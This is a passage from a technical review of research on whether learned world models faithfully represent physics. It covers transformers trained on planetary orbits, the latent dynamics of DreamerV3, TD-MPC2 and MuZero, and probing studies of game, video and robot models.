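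Using the trained model that Vafa and colleagues had released, the team fitted a linear probe to predict each coordinate from its embedding, with an R² of about 0.86. The model had learned roughly where the bins lie but not their fine order, so the points of a circular orbit became four diffuse clusters.

They measured how this depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D, using small transformers and simple sine waves:

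1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, improvement slowed markedly as the data grew. Cutting the number to 128 helped a great deal, but with too few bins, the positions become too coarse to predict well.

Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, since the map is then part of the input. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to rollouts, where small errors in their first model with continuous coordinates grew until planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Bins limit this error growth because every prediction must be one of a fixed set of values. Adding random noise to the past positions during training also limits it, because the model learns to continue from slightly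 wrong inputs. Without noise, continuous coordinates could lose to bins when there was a lot of data, but with the best noise level they beat the best choice of bins at every data size tested.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning gravity, since the force depends on distance, but that seems too strong. The embeddings are only the first layer, and later layers can correct for their poor ordering. The model could hardly predict positions with an R² above 0.9999 if the embeddings had lost the spatial information.

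### Ellipses with a long context, forces with a short one

Fixing the coordinates did not produce Newton's law. For that, Liu and colleagues had to change the context length, the number of past positions that the transformer can use.

A Newtonian prediction needs only two. If r₀ is the previous position of the planet relative to the star, r₁ the current one and Δt the time between them, then for short steps

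next position ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ − Δt² · GM · r₁/|r₁|³,

where M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet in a straight line, and the last one bends its path towards the star. The alternative is to do what Kepler did: fit an ellipse to all the past positions and move the planet further along it.

The team trained transformers on simulated orbits around a fixed sun, with GM always equal to 1. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the ellipse, described by the lengths of its two half-axes and a vector pointing to the planet's closest approach. The scores are R² values.

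| Context length | Force | Ellipse | Long rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

Liu and colleagues call the first kind of model Newtonian and the second Keplerian. When the star's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on it, and vice versa, apart from special cases such as perfect circles. The two descriptions therefore differ only by a change of coordinates. In Newton's description all the numbers change from moment to moment, while in Kepler's only the planet's place on the ellipse changes, and the ellipse's size, shape and orientation stay constant. Since either description can predict perfectly, a scientist who wants the force has to add a reason other than accuracy to prefer the Newtonian model.

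Limiting the context is a structural constraint because it restricts which inputs the transition function may use, whatever the effect on accuracy. The model can still compute the ellipse, since two positions are enough when GM is fixed, but it loses the advantage of fitting a curve to a hundred points. The constraint leaves a lot of freedom because it does not determine how the hidden numbers are arranged, and any rotation of them would leave the linear probe's R² unchanged. Experiments found the force in an easily readable form, but there is no proof that it must appear that way.

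The constraint also assumes that the next position depends only on the previous two. That holds in this simulation but not in the 2025 data, where the star's mass varies from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's. The mass can't be determined from two positions, so a model would need at least a third. Rounding the positions also loses information. Each bin is 0.0143 AU wide, and in one week the Sun's pull bends the Earth's path away from a straight line by about 0.014 AU. For Jupiter, the bend is about 27 times smaller, too small to detect after rounding. It is large enough to detect in the half-yearly sequences, but there the Earth covers half its orbit between observations. A long history is therefore useful for predicting the 2025 data, and cutting a model's context to two positions would probably ruin its predictions.

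Even on the simpler data, the short-context models are less accurate over long rollouts than the long-context ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which affects a curve fitted through many points less than a force calculated from two. In a blog post on the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues against a hard limit on context length for tasks such as video generation, which require consistency over long stretches. Liu suggests restricting only some of the transformer's attention heads (the components that look back at earlier inputs) to recent steps, and also training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, where fitting ellipses fails but calculating forces still works.

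### A limit of transformers, or of the test?

Vafa said of the 2025 result in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that "even for something like basic mechanics," such models seem to have "a long way to go." Liu argues that the transformer had a world model all along, namely Kepler's. The evidence is indirect. Liu and colleagues found ellipses in their own transformers, which used continuous coordinates and were trained on one planet orbiting one kind of star. They tested only the embeddings of the 2025 model.

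Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) posed a more direct challenge in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, arguing that fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and also fitted a linear probe to the frozen model. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the probe's force predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned model. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned model's correlation was about −0.9, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away. Fine-tuning had also made speed and distance from the star, but not mass, harder to read from the neurons that changed most.

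Their fine-tuning data contained a single star mass, which they think made the model more likely to drop quantities it no longer needed. The frozen probe learned from 10,000 trajectories, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. Narrow data also can't explain all of the original study's results, because the formulas in the table came from a model fine-tuned on thousands of systems with varied stars.

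Fine-tuning can also make a model seem to have learned more in its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues tested models that predicted a simulated supernova badly. A frozen probe could not read the internal energy from these models (its average error was 140%), but full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%. That low error must largely reflect what the models learned during fine-tuning.

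Their claim to have recovered Newton's law is weaker. The best formula from the frozen probe is 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, and neither of the two runners-up they list contains a 1/r² term. The probe did poorly on Venus, with a correlation of about 0.4, and its estimate of the size of the force on Uranus was off by about 70%. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, roughly in line with the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found for long contexts. Both results suggest that a model with a long context contains an approximate representation of the force.

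This need not contradict Vafa and colleagues, who measured something else. A frozen probe tests whether the force can be read from the model, while their inductive bias probe tests whether the model uses the Newtonian state when it learns a new task from few examples. A model can pass the first test and fail the second. Monitoring a model depends mainly on the first, while adapting an orbit model to other physics problems requires the second.

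The most recent follow-up, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026), kept the 7,000 bins and the long context but used only 100,000 orbits for training. In one version, a small extra network had to predict the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, from the latent state. This network plays no part in forecasting, but with it the squared position error fell from 1.08 to 0.14 AU², averaged over three training runs. Results for the plain model varied widely between runs, but the improvement appeared in all three, and in all five runs of a later comparison. Supervising the force directly did not help, and the average error rose to 4.88 AU², again with large variation.

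They also repeated the force test, fine-tuning on 25 labelled points per orbit. The score was the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The plain model scored 0.34. A version that used positions relative to the star, with an added loss on how the latent state changes over time, scored 0.54. These figures come from a single pretraining run, but they suggest that the 2025 failure depends at least partly on the setup. But when Christou and colleagues froze the same type of model and fitted a linear probe for acceleration, the error was 99% of the error from always predicting zero. So their model learned something about force when fine-tuned but had almost no readable acceleration when frozen, the reverse of what Internò and colleagues found. The two teams' models differ in too many ways to say why, including the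 range of masses and a hundredfold difference in the number of training orbits.

The later experiments suggest that the 2025 result does not reflect a general limit of transformers. Liu and colleagues got a nearly exact force from a transformer by changing its inputs and context. But they used a simpler setting and chose a constraint already knowing that gravity depends only on the current state. No one has yet shown that a transformer trained on the original data, without such help, yields Newton's full law with both masses.

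All these tests also need a candidate answer in advance. Vafa and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which can only compare a model with a state that someone has specified. Liu and colleagues say the same of linear probes. They found ellipses in the long-context model because they knew from Kepler's work to look for them.

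## DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and MuZero: good control without a faithful latent state

DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and MuZero choose actions as well as make predictions, unlike the orbit transformer, which only predicts. Each learns a dynamics model while it learns to play a game or move a simulated robot, and its developers judge it mainly by the reward it collects. A model can collect a high reward even if its latent state predicts the physics badly.

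All three are reinforcement learning methods, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, where a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, for some γ slightly below 1. Values make short plans workable because the agent can roll its model forward a few steps and use the value of the last state as an estimate of all later reward.

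### DreamerV3: images, reward and discrete codes

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with the same settings throughout. DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a staged curriculum.

Its latent state has two parts. The recurrent part, m, is a list of ordinary numbers that carries memory from one step to the next. The categorical part, c, is a set of variables that each take one of a fixed number of values, like a row of dials with numbered positions. At each step the model first updates its memory,

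m_t = f(m_{t−1}, c_{t−1}, a_{t−1}),

and the encoder then sets the dials from m_t and the current image. A second network guesses the dials from m_t alone. Rollouts have no images, so there the guesses replace the encoder.

DreamerV3's loss penalizes errors in the reconstructed image, the predicted reward and the prediction of whether the episode continues. It also penalizes the gap between the predicted codes and the encoder's codes. Training narrows this gap mostly by improving the predictions but also, with a tenth of the weight, by making the encoder's codes easier to predict. To prevent collapse, the gap penalty switches off when the gap is below about 1.44 bits, and the reconstruction loss keeps information in the latent state.

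DreamerV3 performed worse when Hafner and colleagues stopped the reconstruction error from shaping its latent state than when they stopped the reward and value errors from doing so. Training therefore favors a latent state that holds much more than the task needs. The policy learns from 16-step rollouts, with a learned value function estimating later rewards, and the agent then acts without further planning.

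The training loss does not require each variable in a discrete code to stand for a recognizable property, such as "holding a key" or "facing north". A variable's values can be renumbered without any effect if the other networks adjust to match. A variable can also mix properties. Suppose one variable shows whether a pendulum is left or right of its lowest point, and a second shows whether it is moving left or right. If the second is replaced with one that shows whether the side and the direction match, the pair still holds the same information, but anyone who reads the second variable as the direction of motion will be wrong in half of all states.

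DreamerV3 predicts each categorical variable in its latent state separately, so when the next state is uncertain, training penalises codes that make these variables depend on each other. This penalty almost vanishes when the next state is nearly certain, as in a simulated pendulum. The recurrent part of the latent state has no such constraint, and it can store whatever the categorical variables leave out.

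### TD-MPC2: predicting its own next latent state

TD-MPC2 has no decoder. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and does not necessarily lead to good control. They want a model that predicts the outcomes of actions, meaning returns, and they train it on

‖f(h(x), a) − h(x′)‖² + reward error + value error.

The first term is the latent-prediction loss described earlier, with h(x′) treated as a fixed target. The other two help prevent collapse because they require the latent state to differ between situations that lead to different rewards or values, but they don't require it to keep any other information.

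Hansen and colleagues also divide the latent state into groups and normalize it so that the numbers in each group are positive and sum to 1. This keeps training stable and fixes the scale, but it doesn't constrain what each group represents, and changing the order of the groups doesn't affect the predictions.

To choose an action, TD-MPC2 samples many action sequences, rolls each one forward three steps, and adds up the predicted rewards and the value of the final state. It concentrates its next samples around the best sequences, repeats this a few times, and carries out only the first action. With the same settings it did well on 104 control tasks, and a single 317-million-parameter model learned 80 tasks at once. Because planning uses only three steps of prediction, the transition function can be badly wrong at step 30 without affecting the choice of action if the value function is good.

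### MuZero and the case for leaving things out

MuZero, built at DeepMind in 2019, constrains its latent state even less. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict only the reward, value and policy over five steps. The loss never compares a rolled-out latent state with the encoding of what happened next. They write that the state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it" and that the agent is free to invent whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning. MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on 57 Atari games.

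Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, present this freedom as an advantage. Their argument is that a model of limited size should spend its capacity on what planning will use. Planning with values relies on one calculation, the Bellman update, which estimates the worth of a state s from the next reward r and the next state s′:

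(Tv)(s) = average of [r + γ·v(s′)],

where v is any function that assigns numbers to states and the average runs over the policy's actions and their outcomes. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they always give the same result for this update. In the team's experiments on small tasks, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions, especially when the models had little capacity.

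*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze where the only reward is for reaching a goal, so a square d steps away has value γᵈ. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, every square three steps from the goal is worth 0.729. A model can therefore confuse two such squares in opposite corners of the maze and still get every value right.

Adding more policies and functions to the requirement rules out more models, and if the functions can be arbitrary, only the true model eventually remains. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the model give the correct value for every policy, which many different models can do. All of these models lead to optimal plans, but they may give any dynamics to parts of the state that never affect value. The same paper shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training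 loss limits the error on this weaker requirement.

Value equivalence allows more freedom than a change of coordinates, which keeps all the information. If the household robot should move a cup without touching a knife, but the reward depends only on the cup, a value-equivalent model can represent the knife in any position or leave it out. If the knife is left out, no probe can recover it from the latent state. This is harmless for planning the original task, as Grimm and colleagues say, but it's a serious defect for a person who wants to check the plan for dangers that the reward doesn't cover.

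Training on many goals reduces the problem. Letcher and colleagues prove that an agent's values for a sufficiently varied set of goals determine the environment's transition rule. Their method, P-learning, starts with a candidate rule and adjusts it until the Bellman equation holds for the agent's values. For reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, four goals were enough to extract an accurate rule. All four goals concerned position, yet policies trained only inside the extracted model came close to optimal on goals about speed. However, the method needs the true state variables and the reward functions as inputs. It shows that an agent's values can contain knowledge of the dynamics, but the extracted rule is expressed in variables the researchers supply, so it doesn't explain what the numbers in a latent state mean.

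*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) also raises a technical objection to MuZero's kind of loss. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 with 70% probability and to a state worth 0 otherwise. The loss compares the value of one sampled prediction with the value of one real outcome. A model with the correct probabilities has an average squared error of 0.42, because its sample often differs from the outcome by chance. A model that always predicts the good state has an error of 0.30, so training pushes the model toward that prediction, even though it overestimates the value. The paper proposes a correction.

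MuZero avoids the problem because its transition function is deterministic and can output a single latent state with a value of 0.7. That value is correct, but the latent state corresponds to neither of the two possible outcomes.

### Models that work only near the agent's own behaviour

In practice, MuZero's model does not even achieve value equivalence. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 30 agents on cart-pole, 30 on Lunar Lander (a spacecraft landing game) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. It compared the discounted rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually produced.

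For the agent's own policy, predictions one or two steps ahead were accurate, but the error grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested (ten steps for the first two games and five for Breakout). The team then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in cart-pole, or four in the other games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards. Models from early in training were also poor at estimating how well the agent's later, better policies would perform, at least in cart-pole and Lunar Lander. This limits how much planning can improve an agent, because a model that underestimates a better policy will not lead the search to it.

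MuZero's policy network normally guides its search toward promising moves. He et al. removed this guidance and also replaced the value network with random play inside the model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In cart-pole it worked somewhat, but far less well than the same search with the true rules. The guidance seems to help partly by keeping the search among actions where the model is accurate.

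These results may not carry over to every game. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's learned model worked as well as the true rules even when the search ran about a hundred times longer than in training, although the policy network guided that search.

DreamerV3 has a similar weakness despite learning to reconstruct images. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze the finished models of five agents and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. They then tested the new policies in real Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The original DreamerV3 agent scored −5.5, while the new policy trained in its model scored −20.9. For STORM, another of the agents, the score dropped from 18.7 to −21.0. In 23 of 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse than the original DreamerV3 agent.

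When another program's policy controlled the frozen models, the ball sometimes vanished or turned around in mid-air. The ball covers only a few pixels, so an image loss gives it little weight. Adding a penalty for errors in those pixels raised the score of policies trained on DreamerV3's generated images from −19.2 to −13.4, which is still poor.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a model which keeps receiving new data only needs to be accurate in situations close to the agent's current behavior. They tested this by freezing models partway through training while the policy kept learning. DreamerV3 got worse, as they expected, but one of the other agents did not, so the explanation is at best partial. They also had only one training run per original agent.

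### Two conditions for a faithful model

Game scores and reward errors measure a model only through a task. To test latent dynamics directly, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define a faithful model by two conditions, which must hold once the encoder has seen enough frames:

- Rolling the latent state forward under an action gives the same result as letting the world move and encoding the new observation: f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}.
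- Two different physical states never have the same latent state.

The second condition excludes collapse. MuZero's loss enforces neither condition, TD-MPC2's loss includes the first but not the second, and DreamerV3 has approximate versions of both. The change-of-coordinates argument shows that a faithful latent state need not be readable. But faithfulness is close to a precondition for reading a plan, because if rolled-out latent states drift from the encodings of what actually happens, even a perfect probe will decode a future that won't occur.

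They measure the first condition with latent rollout consistency (LRC). For a horizon of H steps, let z_H be the encoding of what really happened and ẑ_H the latent state that the rollout predicted. Then

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z_H − ẑ_H‖² / Σ‖z_H − z̄_H‖²,

where the sums run over all test episodes and z̄_H is the average encoding. This is an R² for whole latent states, given here as a percentage. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the latent state leaves the score unchanged. Stretching only some of its directions can change the score of an imperfect model, so comparisons between models need care. As a check, the team decoded the predicted latent states into physical quantities and scored those instead. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.81, averaged over horizons of 1 to 30 steps, although most models that work from images looked somewhat better on the physical score.

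LRC can be low even when the transition function is correct. In one test, the planner used the exact rules of cart-pole instead of a learned model, but its encoder was noisy. The rollout amplified small errors in the starting state, so LRC at 30 steps collapsed, although the reward could stay high.

### High reward with inaccurate rollouts

The main experiment covers DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, but not MuZero. LeWorldModel learns without any reward and relies on a separate planner. The tasks are to swing up a pendulum, swing up the pole of a cart-pole, and move the tip of the reacher arm to a target. Each model was trained four times on the true physical state and four times on images. The test data are 1,000 episodes per task with random actions. Because DreamerV3's transitions are stochastic, the team averaged 500 of its rollouts before scoring.

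DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards with images as input, even though their LRC was low at 30 steps, less than a second of simulated time. Their rollouts were much better with true states as input. On cart-pole, LRC at 30 steps was then 82% for DreamerV3 and 83% for TD-MPC2, with rewards of 871 and 878 out of about 1,000.

Random actions might be an unfair test for models that learned mostly from purposeful ones, so the team repeated the test on episodes that each agent produced with its own controller. LRC was equal or lower in every case except LeWorldModel with images on reacher. This makes unfamiliar states an unlikely explanation, but the predictions may still have been more accurate on these episodes. LRC divides the error by the variation, and an agent's own episodes vary less, so a smaller error can give the same score. The result is therefore compatible with what He and colleagues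 found for MuZero.

Part of the problem lies in the encoding. Nonlinear probes recovered positions with errors of 0 to 7% in most conditions, relative to a control trained on shuffled data. Velocity errors were 3 to 22%, and they were consistently larger for models that worked from images. To see how much this matters, the team trained new cart-pole models whose encoders received the true velocities along with the images. The rollouts received no velocities after the first step.

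| Model (cart-pole) | LRC at 10 steps, true state | LRC at 10 steps, images | LRC at 10 steps, images and true velocities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The velocities helped TD-MPC2 a great deal but made DreamerV3 worse. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tentatively suggest that DreamerV3's encoder received the velocities but the network that predicts the encoder's output did not, so the two no longer matched. Even for TD-MPC2, the gain had faded by 30 steps. A version with one frame and the true velocities had an LRC of 79.5% at 10 steps but only 5.0% at 30, yet it still earned a reward of 865.

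The other difficulty is the form of the input, as the invertible scrambling of cart-pole's state showed. LeWorldModel's controller worked with one scrambling layer but failed with two, where the error in decoded positions rose from about 0.5% to more than 1.5%. Control can therefore fail even when the encoding becomes only slightly less accurate.

### Accurate short rollouts with poor control

LeWorldModel also shows that a model can have a faithful latent state and still control poorly. With images, its LRC on cart-pole was 96.7% at 10 steps, far above the other two models, but its reward was only 151. With one frame and the true velocities, its LRC was 99.3% at 10 steps and 94.4% at 30, but its reward was still only 195. It has no value function to estimate reward beyond the end of a rollout, so its planner has to find the whole swing-up within rollouts, and the swing-up takes more than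 30 steps.

LRC may also overstate how good the model is here. Each rollout starts at the beginning of an episode, when the cart and pole are nearly still, so a missing velocity probably matters less than it would in mid-swing. Given a single frame and no velocities, LeWorldModel still had an LRC of 79.4% at 10 steps, although probes could not recover the velocities at all.

### What TD-MPC2 can do with its latent dynamics alone

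If the value function and policy make up for poor rollouts, removing them should show how well the transition function predicts on its own. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider froze TD-MPC2's encoder and transition function, discarded its reward, value and policy networks, and trained a small probe to decode physical states from latent states. A planner then chose the actions whose decoded rollouts stayed closest to a goal state, such as an upright pole at rest.

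This planner did little better than random actions on the two swing-up tasks when it looked ten or fewer steps ahead. The complete agent solves them while looking only three steps ahead, so most of its information about later rewards must come from its value function. With horizons of 20 to 50 steps or more, models trained on true states scored about 900, matching the complete agent. Models trained on images levelled off at about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on cart-pole. On reacher, both kinds of model reached about 950 with a single step of lookahead, since moving straight towards the target is enough.

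This is the most direct evidence that good control can hide bad dynamics. However, the probe learned from encoded latent states and may misread rolled-out states that have drifted away from them, so some of the lost reward could come from the probe. Whether the error comes from the probe or the dynamics hardly matters to a user, since anyone who inspects a plan by decoding it will have the same problem.

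The team also examined the published 317-million-parameter version of TD-MPC2, which learned 30 tasks with 11 different simulated bodies and receives physical states instead of images. Across the tasks, reward and LRC at 30 steps were uncorrelated (ρ = −0.11, p = 0.56). This alone is weak evidence, because tasks differ in how hard they are and how much foresight they need. The individual tasks provide stronger evidence. On most of those with a two-legged walker, the agent earned close to the maximum reward even though its LRC at 30 steps was near zero.

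Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider write in their abstract that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment, but their results don't fully support this for models given the true state as input. On cart-pole, the state-input version of LeWorldModel had an LRC of 99.9% at 30 steps and a reward of 757, planning only with rollouts. The claim fits the image-based models much better. The main tests also cover only three simple deterministic systems, and in the discussion they more carefully present the results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model.

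## Reading a model after training: what probes and interventions find in game, robot and video models

A probe can recover object positions with small errors from the latent states of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, even when these models roll those states forward badly. The change-of-coordinates argument shows only that training may scramble a latent state. If networks tend to store simple quantities in simple ways, an engineer could train a model without constraints and read its latent state afterwards. Several studies from 2026 test this possibility on models of games, videos and robots. They use both probes and interventions, in which a researcher changes the latent state by hand and checks how the predictions change.

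### Object positions in two Atari models

IRIS and DIAMOND, the two models that Zhang probed on Breakout and Pong, give some of the best evidence that an unconstrained model need not be opaque. IRIS turns each image into 16 discrete codes, and a transformer predicts the codes that come next. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which produces the next frame by removing noise step by step. Zhang took the true positions of the ball and paddle from the console's memory for 10,000 frames per game and trained probes on every layer. These are the R² values for Breakout at the best layer:

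| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A negative R² means that the probe predicts new frames worse than always guessing the average would. The ball results are the informative ones, because a probe on the raw pixels cannot find the ball. For the paddle and the score, probes on raw pixels work as well as probes on the models, so the near-perfect values only show that the models preserve information that was already easy to read. In Pong, whose images are simpler, linear probes located the ball with an R² of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

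Most of this comes from the encoder. In IRIS, a probe for the ball's horizontal position already reaches an R² of 0.83 before the transformer, which adds only 0.02. Zhang also probed positions in single frames, not speeds, so the results are better evidence of how the models encode a picture than of how they predict its changes over time.

The choice of layer matters too. At one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball scored −0.27 and a nonlinear one scored 0.91. Someone who tried only the linear probe would have concluded that the model no longer represented the ball.

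Zhang then intervened on IRIS. The weights of a linear probe give the direction w in the latent state along which the probe's output rises fastest. Zhang replaced the latent state h with h + αw and measured how much the predicted codes changed. The change grew steadily with the size of the shift (a correlation of 0.97) and was about 16 times larger for the paddle than for the ball. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions. This seems too strong, because a large enough shift in almost any direction will disturb a network's output, and Zhang reports no shifts in random directions for comparison. The measure also doesn't distinguish a prediction in which the ball has moved to the right from a garbled one.

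### Motion in large video models

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied the encoders of two families of large video models. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting the latent representations of hidden parts of a video, while VideoMAE-v2 reconstructs the missing pixels. The first test used pairs of clips, one of which breaks the laws of physics at a single frame, for instance when an object vanishes or a cube turns into a cone. Linear probes on the early layers of V-JEPA 2 distinguished the clips with only about 50% accuracy, no better than chance. Accuracy jumped to between 85 and 95% about a third of the way through the network, then fell towards the output. The final layer, which normally serves as the latent state, is therefore not the easiest to read. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026)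 found a similar peak at layer 5 of a 12-layer VideoMAE.

For a second test, Joseph and colleagues simulated 392 clips of a ball rolling in a straight line. Probes could read the ball's speed from the first layers onwards, but they could read its direction reliably only from the same one-third point. Before that point, the signals for direction depend on the ball's position in the image, and a probe trained on one half of the frame fails on the other. After that point, the probe works on both halves.

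The team also found that acceleration is readable as early as velocity, and argues that the models, unlike a physics engine, do not compute one from the other. The test is not well suited to this question because every accelerating ball started from rest, so the distance it covered in the clip was enough to determine its acceleration.

To find out what produces the jump, the researchers blocked attention between nearby patches of the video in the layers where the jump occurs. Blocking attention between patches up to three apart in space and one apart in time cut the R² for direction from 0.97 to 0.14. Accuracy on the impossible clips fell from 78% to 62%, but accuracy at recognizing objects in still photographs stayed at about 33%. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because it links the probe's readings to a particular computation in the network.

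Joseph and colleagues next asked how many dimensions of the latent state encode the direction of motion. They trained a probe, removed the dimensions it used, and repeated this with new probes until the probes failed. At the one-third point, this took 40 to 50 rounds. They also tried to edit the latent state so that every ball appeared to move at 90°. When they changed the dimensions used by one to five probes, a separate probe's reading was still off by more than 50° on average. With 20 probes, the error was 12°.

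They take this as evidence against compact physical variables. It may also mean that the network stores many copies of the same information, so the output of a probe that reads all of them barely changes when an edit alters only a few. In either case, direction is hard to edit even though a probe can read it easily. The team used another probe to judge these edits and did not test whether the model would then predict a ball moving in the new direction.

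### Prediction targets change what a probe can find

The probes so far looked for things visible in the video, but in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested quantities that no single frame shows. In their simulation, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and stiffness change between episodes but whose appearance does not. Drag can be inferred from how quickly a gliding object slows down, since its speed decays as e^(−γt), where γ is the drag. Mass can be inferred from how much a push changes the object's speed, and stiffness mainly from the force on the finger, since a stiff object produces a short, high peak.

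All the models predict future latent states from images and actions. Some also receive touch and the finger's own motion as inputs, and some must predict these too. The table gives the R² of linear probes on 16-step stretches that include contact. For comparison, the last row gives results for a network that Tan and colleagues trained directly to estimate the three quantities from all the inputs.

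| Inputs | Extra prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | none | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, touch, finger motion | none | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images, touch, finger motion | touch, finger motion | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Reference network | not applicable | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Stiffness can be read from the latent state of a model that has to predict touch from images alone, but not from that of a model that receives touch without having to predict it. This is because the best prediction under a squared-error loss is the average outcome given what the latent state contains, so a quantity reduces the loss only if knowing it changes that average. Stiff and soft objects move off in nearly the same way after a push, so stiffness does not help to predict future images, but it strongly affects the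 peak force. Giving frames with contact no weight in the touch loss reduced the R² for stiffness to 0.00.

The same reasoning applies to how far ahead a model predicts. Velocity affects the frame 16 steps later much more than the next frame. In one image-only setting, the R² for velocity was 0.30 when the model predicted one step ahead and 0.64 when it also predicted 4 and 16 steps ahead.

In recordings from a real robot arm, a linear probe could read the current force from an untrained network with random weights (R² 0.91), because force was one of the network's inputs. After training on visual targets alone, the R² was −0.16, so training can make a quantity harder to read. When force was both an input and a target, the R² was 0.88. Training the network to predict force without receiving it as an input did not help here (R² −0.21), perhaps because the small greyscale images show too little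 of it.

### Information that never reaches the latent state

*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) separates what the observations contain from what training puts into the latent state. The main experiment uses a DreamerV3-style model that sees images containing four slowly changing variables and a more conspicuous distractor. A linear probe on the images recovers the four variables with an R² of about 0.85. The R² from the model's latent state was only 0.10 when the model had to predict a single reward that combined the four variables, but 0.77 when it had to predict all four.

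When Vakalis then varied the number of independent combinations that the model had to predict from one to four, the number of variables that the probes recovered also rose from one to four. Giving a single target more weight did not let the probes recover a second variable. The experiment measured a case of the information loss that value equivalence permits. The limit applies only to variables that the model does not learn in some other way. In a different task, where reconstructing the images was enough to capture all four variables, a single reward did no harm.

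Those probes were applied only to the categorical part of the latent state, which was also the only part the reward network could read. In an earlier version, the network that predicted the variables could also read the recurrent part. The model then met its target through the recurrent part and did not encode the variables in the categorical part. A probe on one part of a latent state can therefore miss information in the other.

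Another experiment hid a coefficient that sets how strongly each frame depends on the previous one. A simple calculation on pairs of successive frames recovered it with an R² of 0.81, but neither linear nor nonlinear probes found it in the latent states of five trained models. Tracking the coefficient would have lowered the training loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added a small network that had to predict it, the R² from the latent state rose to 0.78 in one run. In a second run, the model memorised its training examples instead, until Vakalis gave the new target ten times as much weight. These are only two runs, but they show that the model could store the coefficient and that training on prediction alone had not led it to do so.

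### Readable and used are different properties

The forecasts in PokeWorld also depend on drag, which the probes barely recover. On stretches with contact, the R² for drag was 0.12 in the model with all inputs and targets. For freely gliding objects, Tan and colleagues then measured how much the predicted distance over 16 steps changes with drag, and divided that slope by the corresponding slope for the true distance. The ratio was 1.04, where 1 means the predictions change with drag as the physics does and 0 means they don't change with drag at all.

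This is partly because drag hardly shows while the finger is pushing, when even the reference network reached only 0.41. The probe did much better on the glides but still fell well short of the reference network's 0.99.

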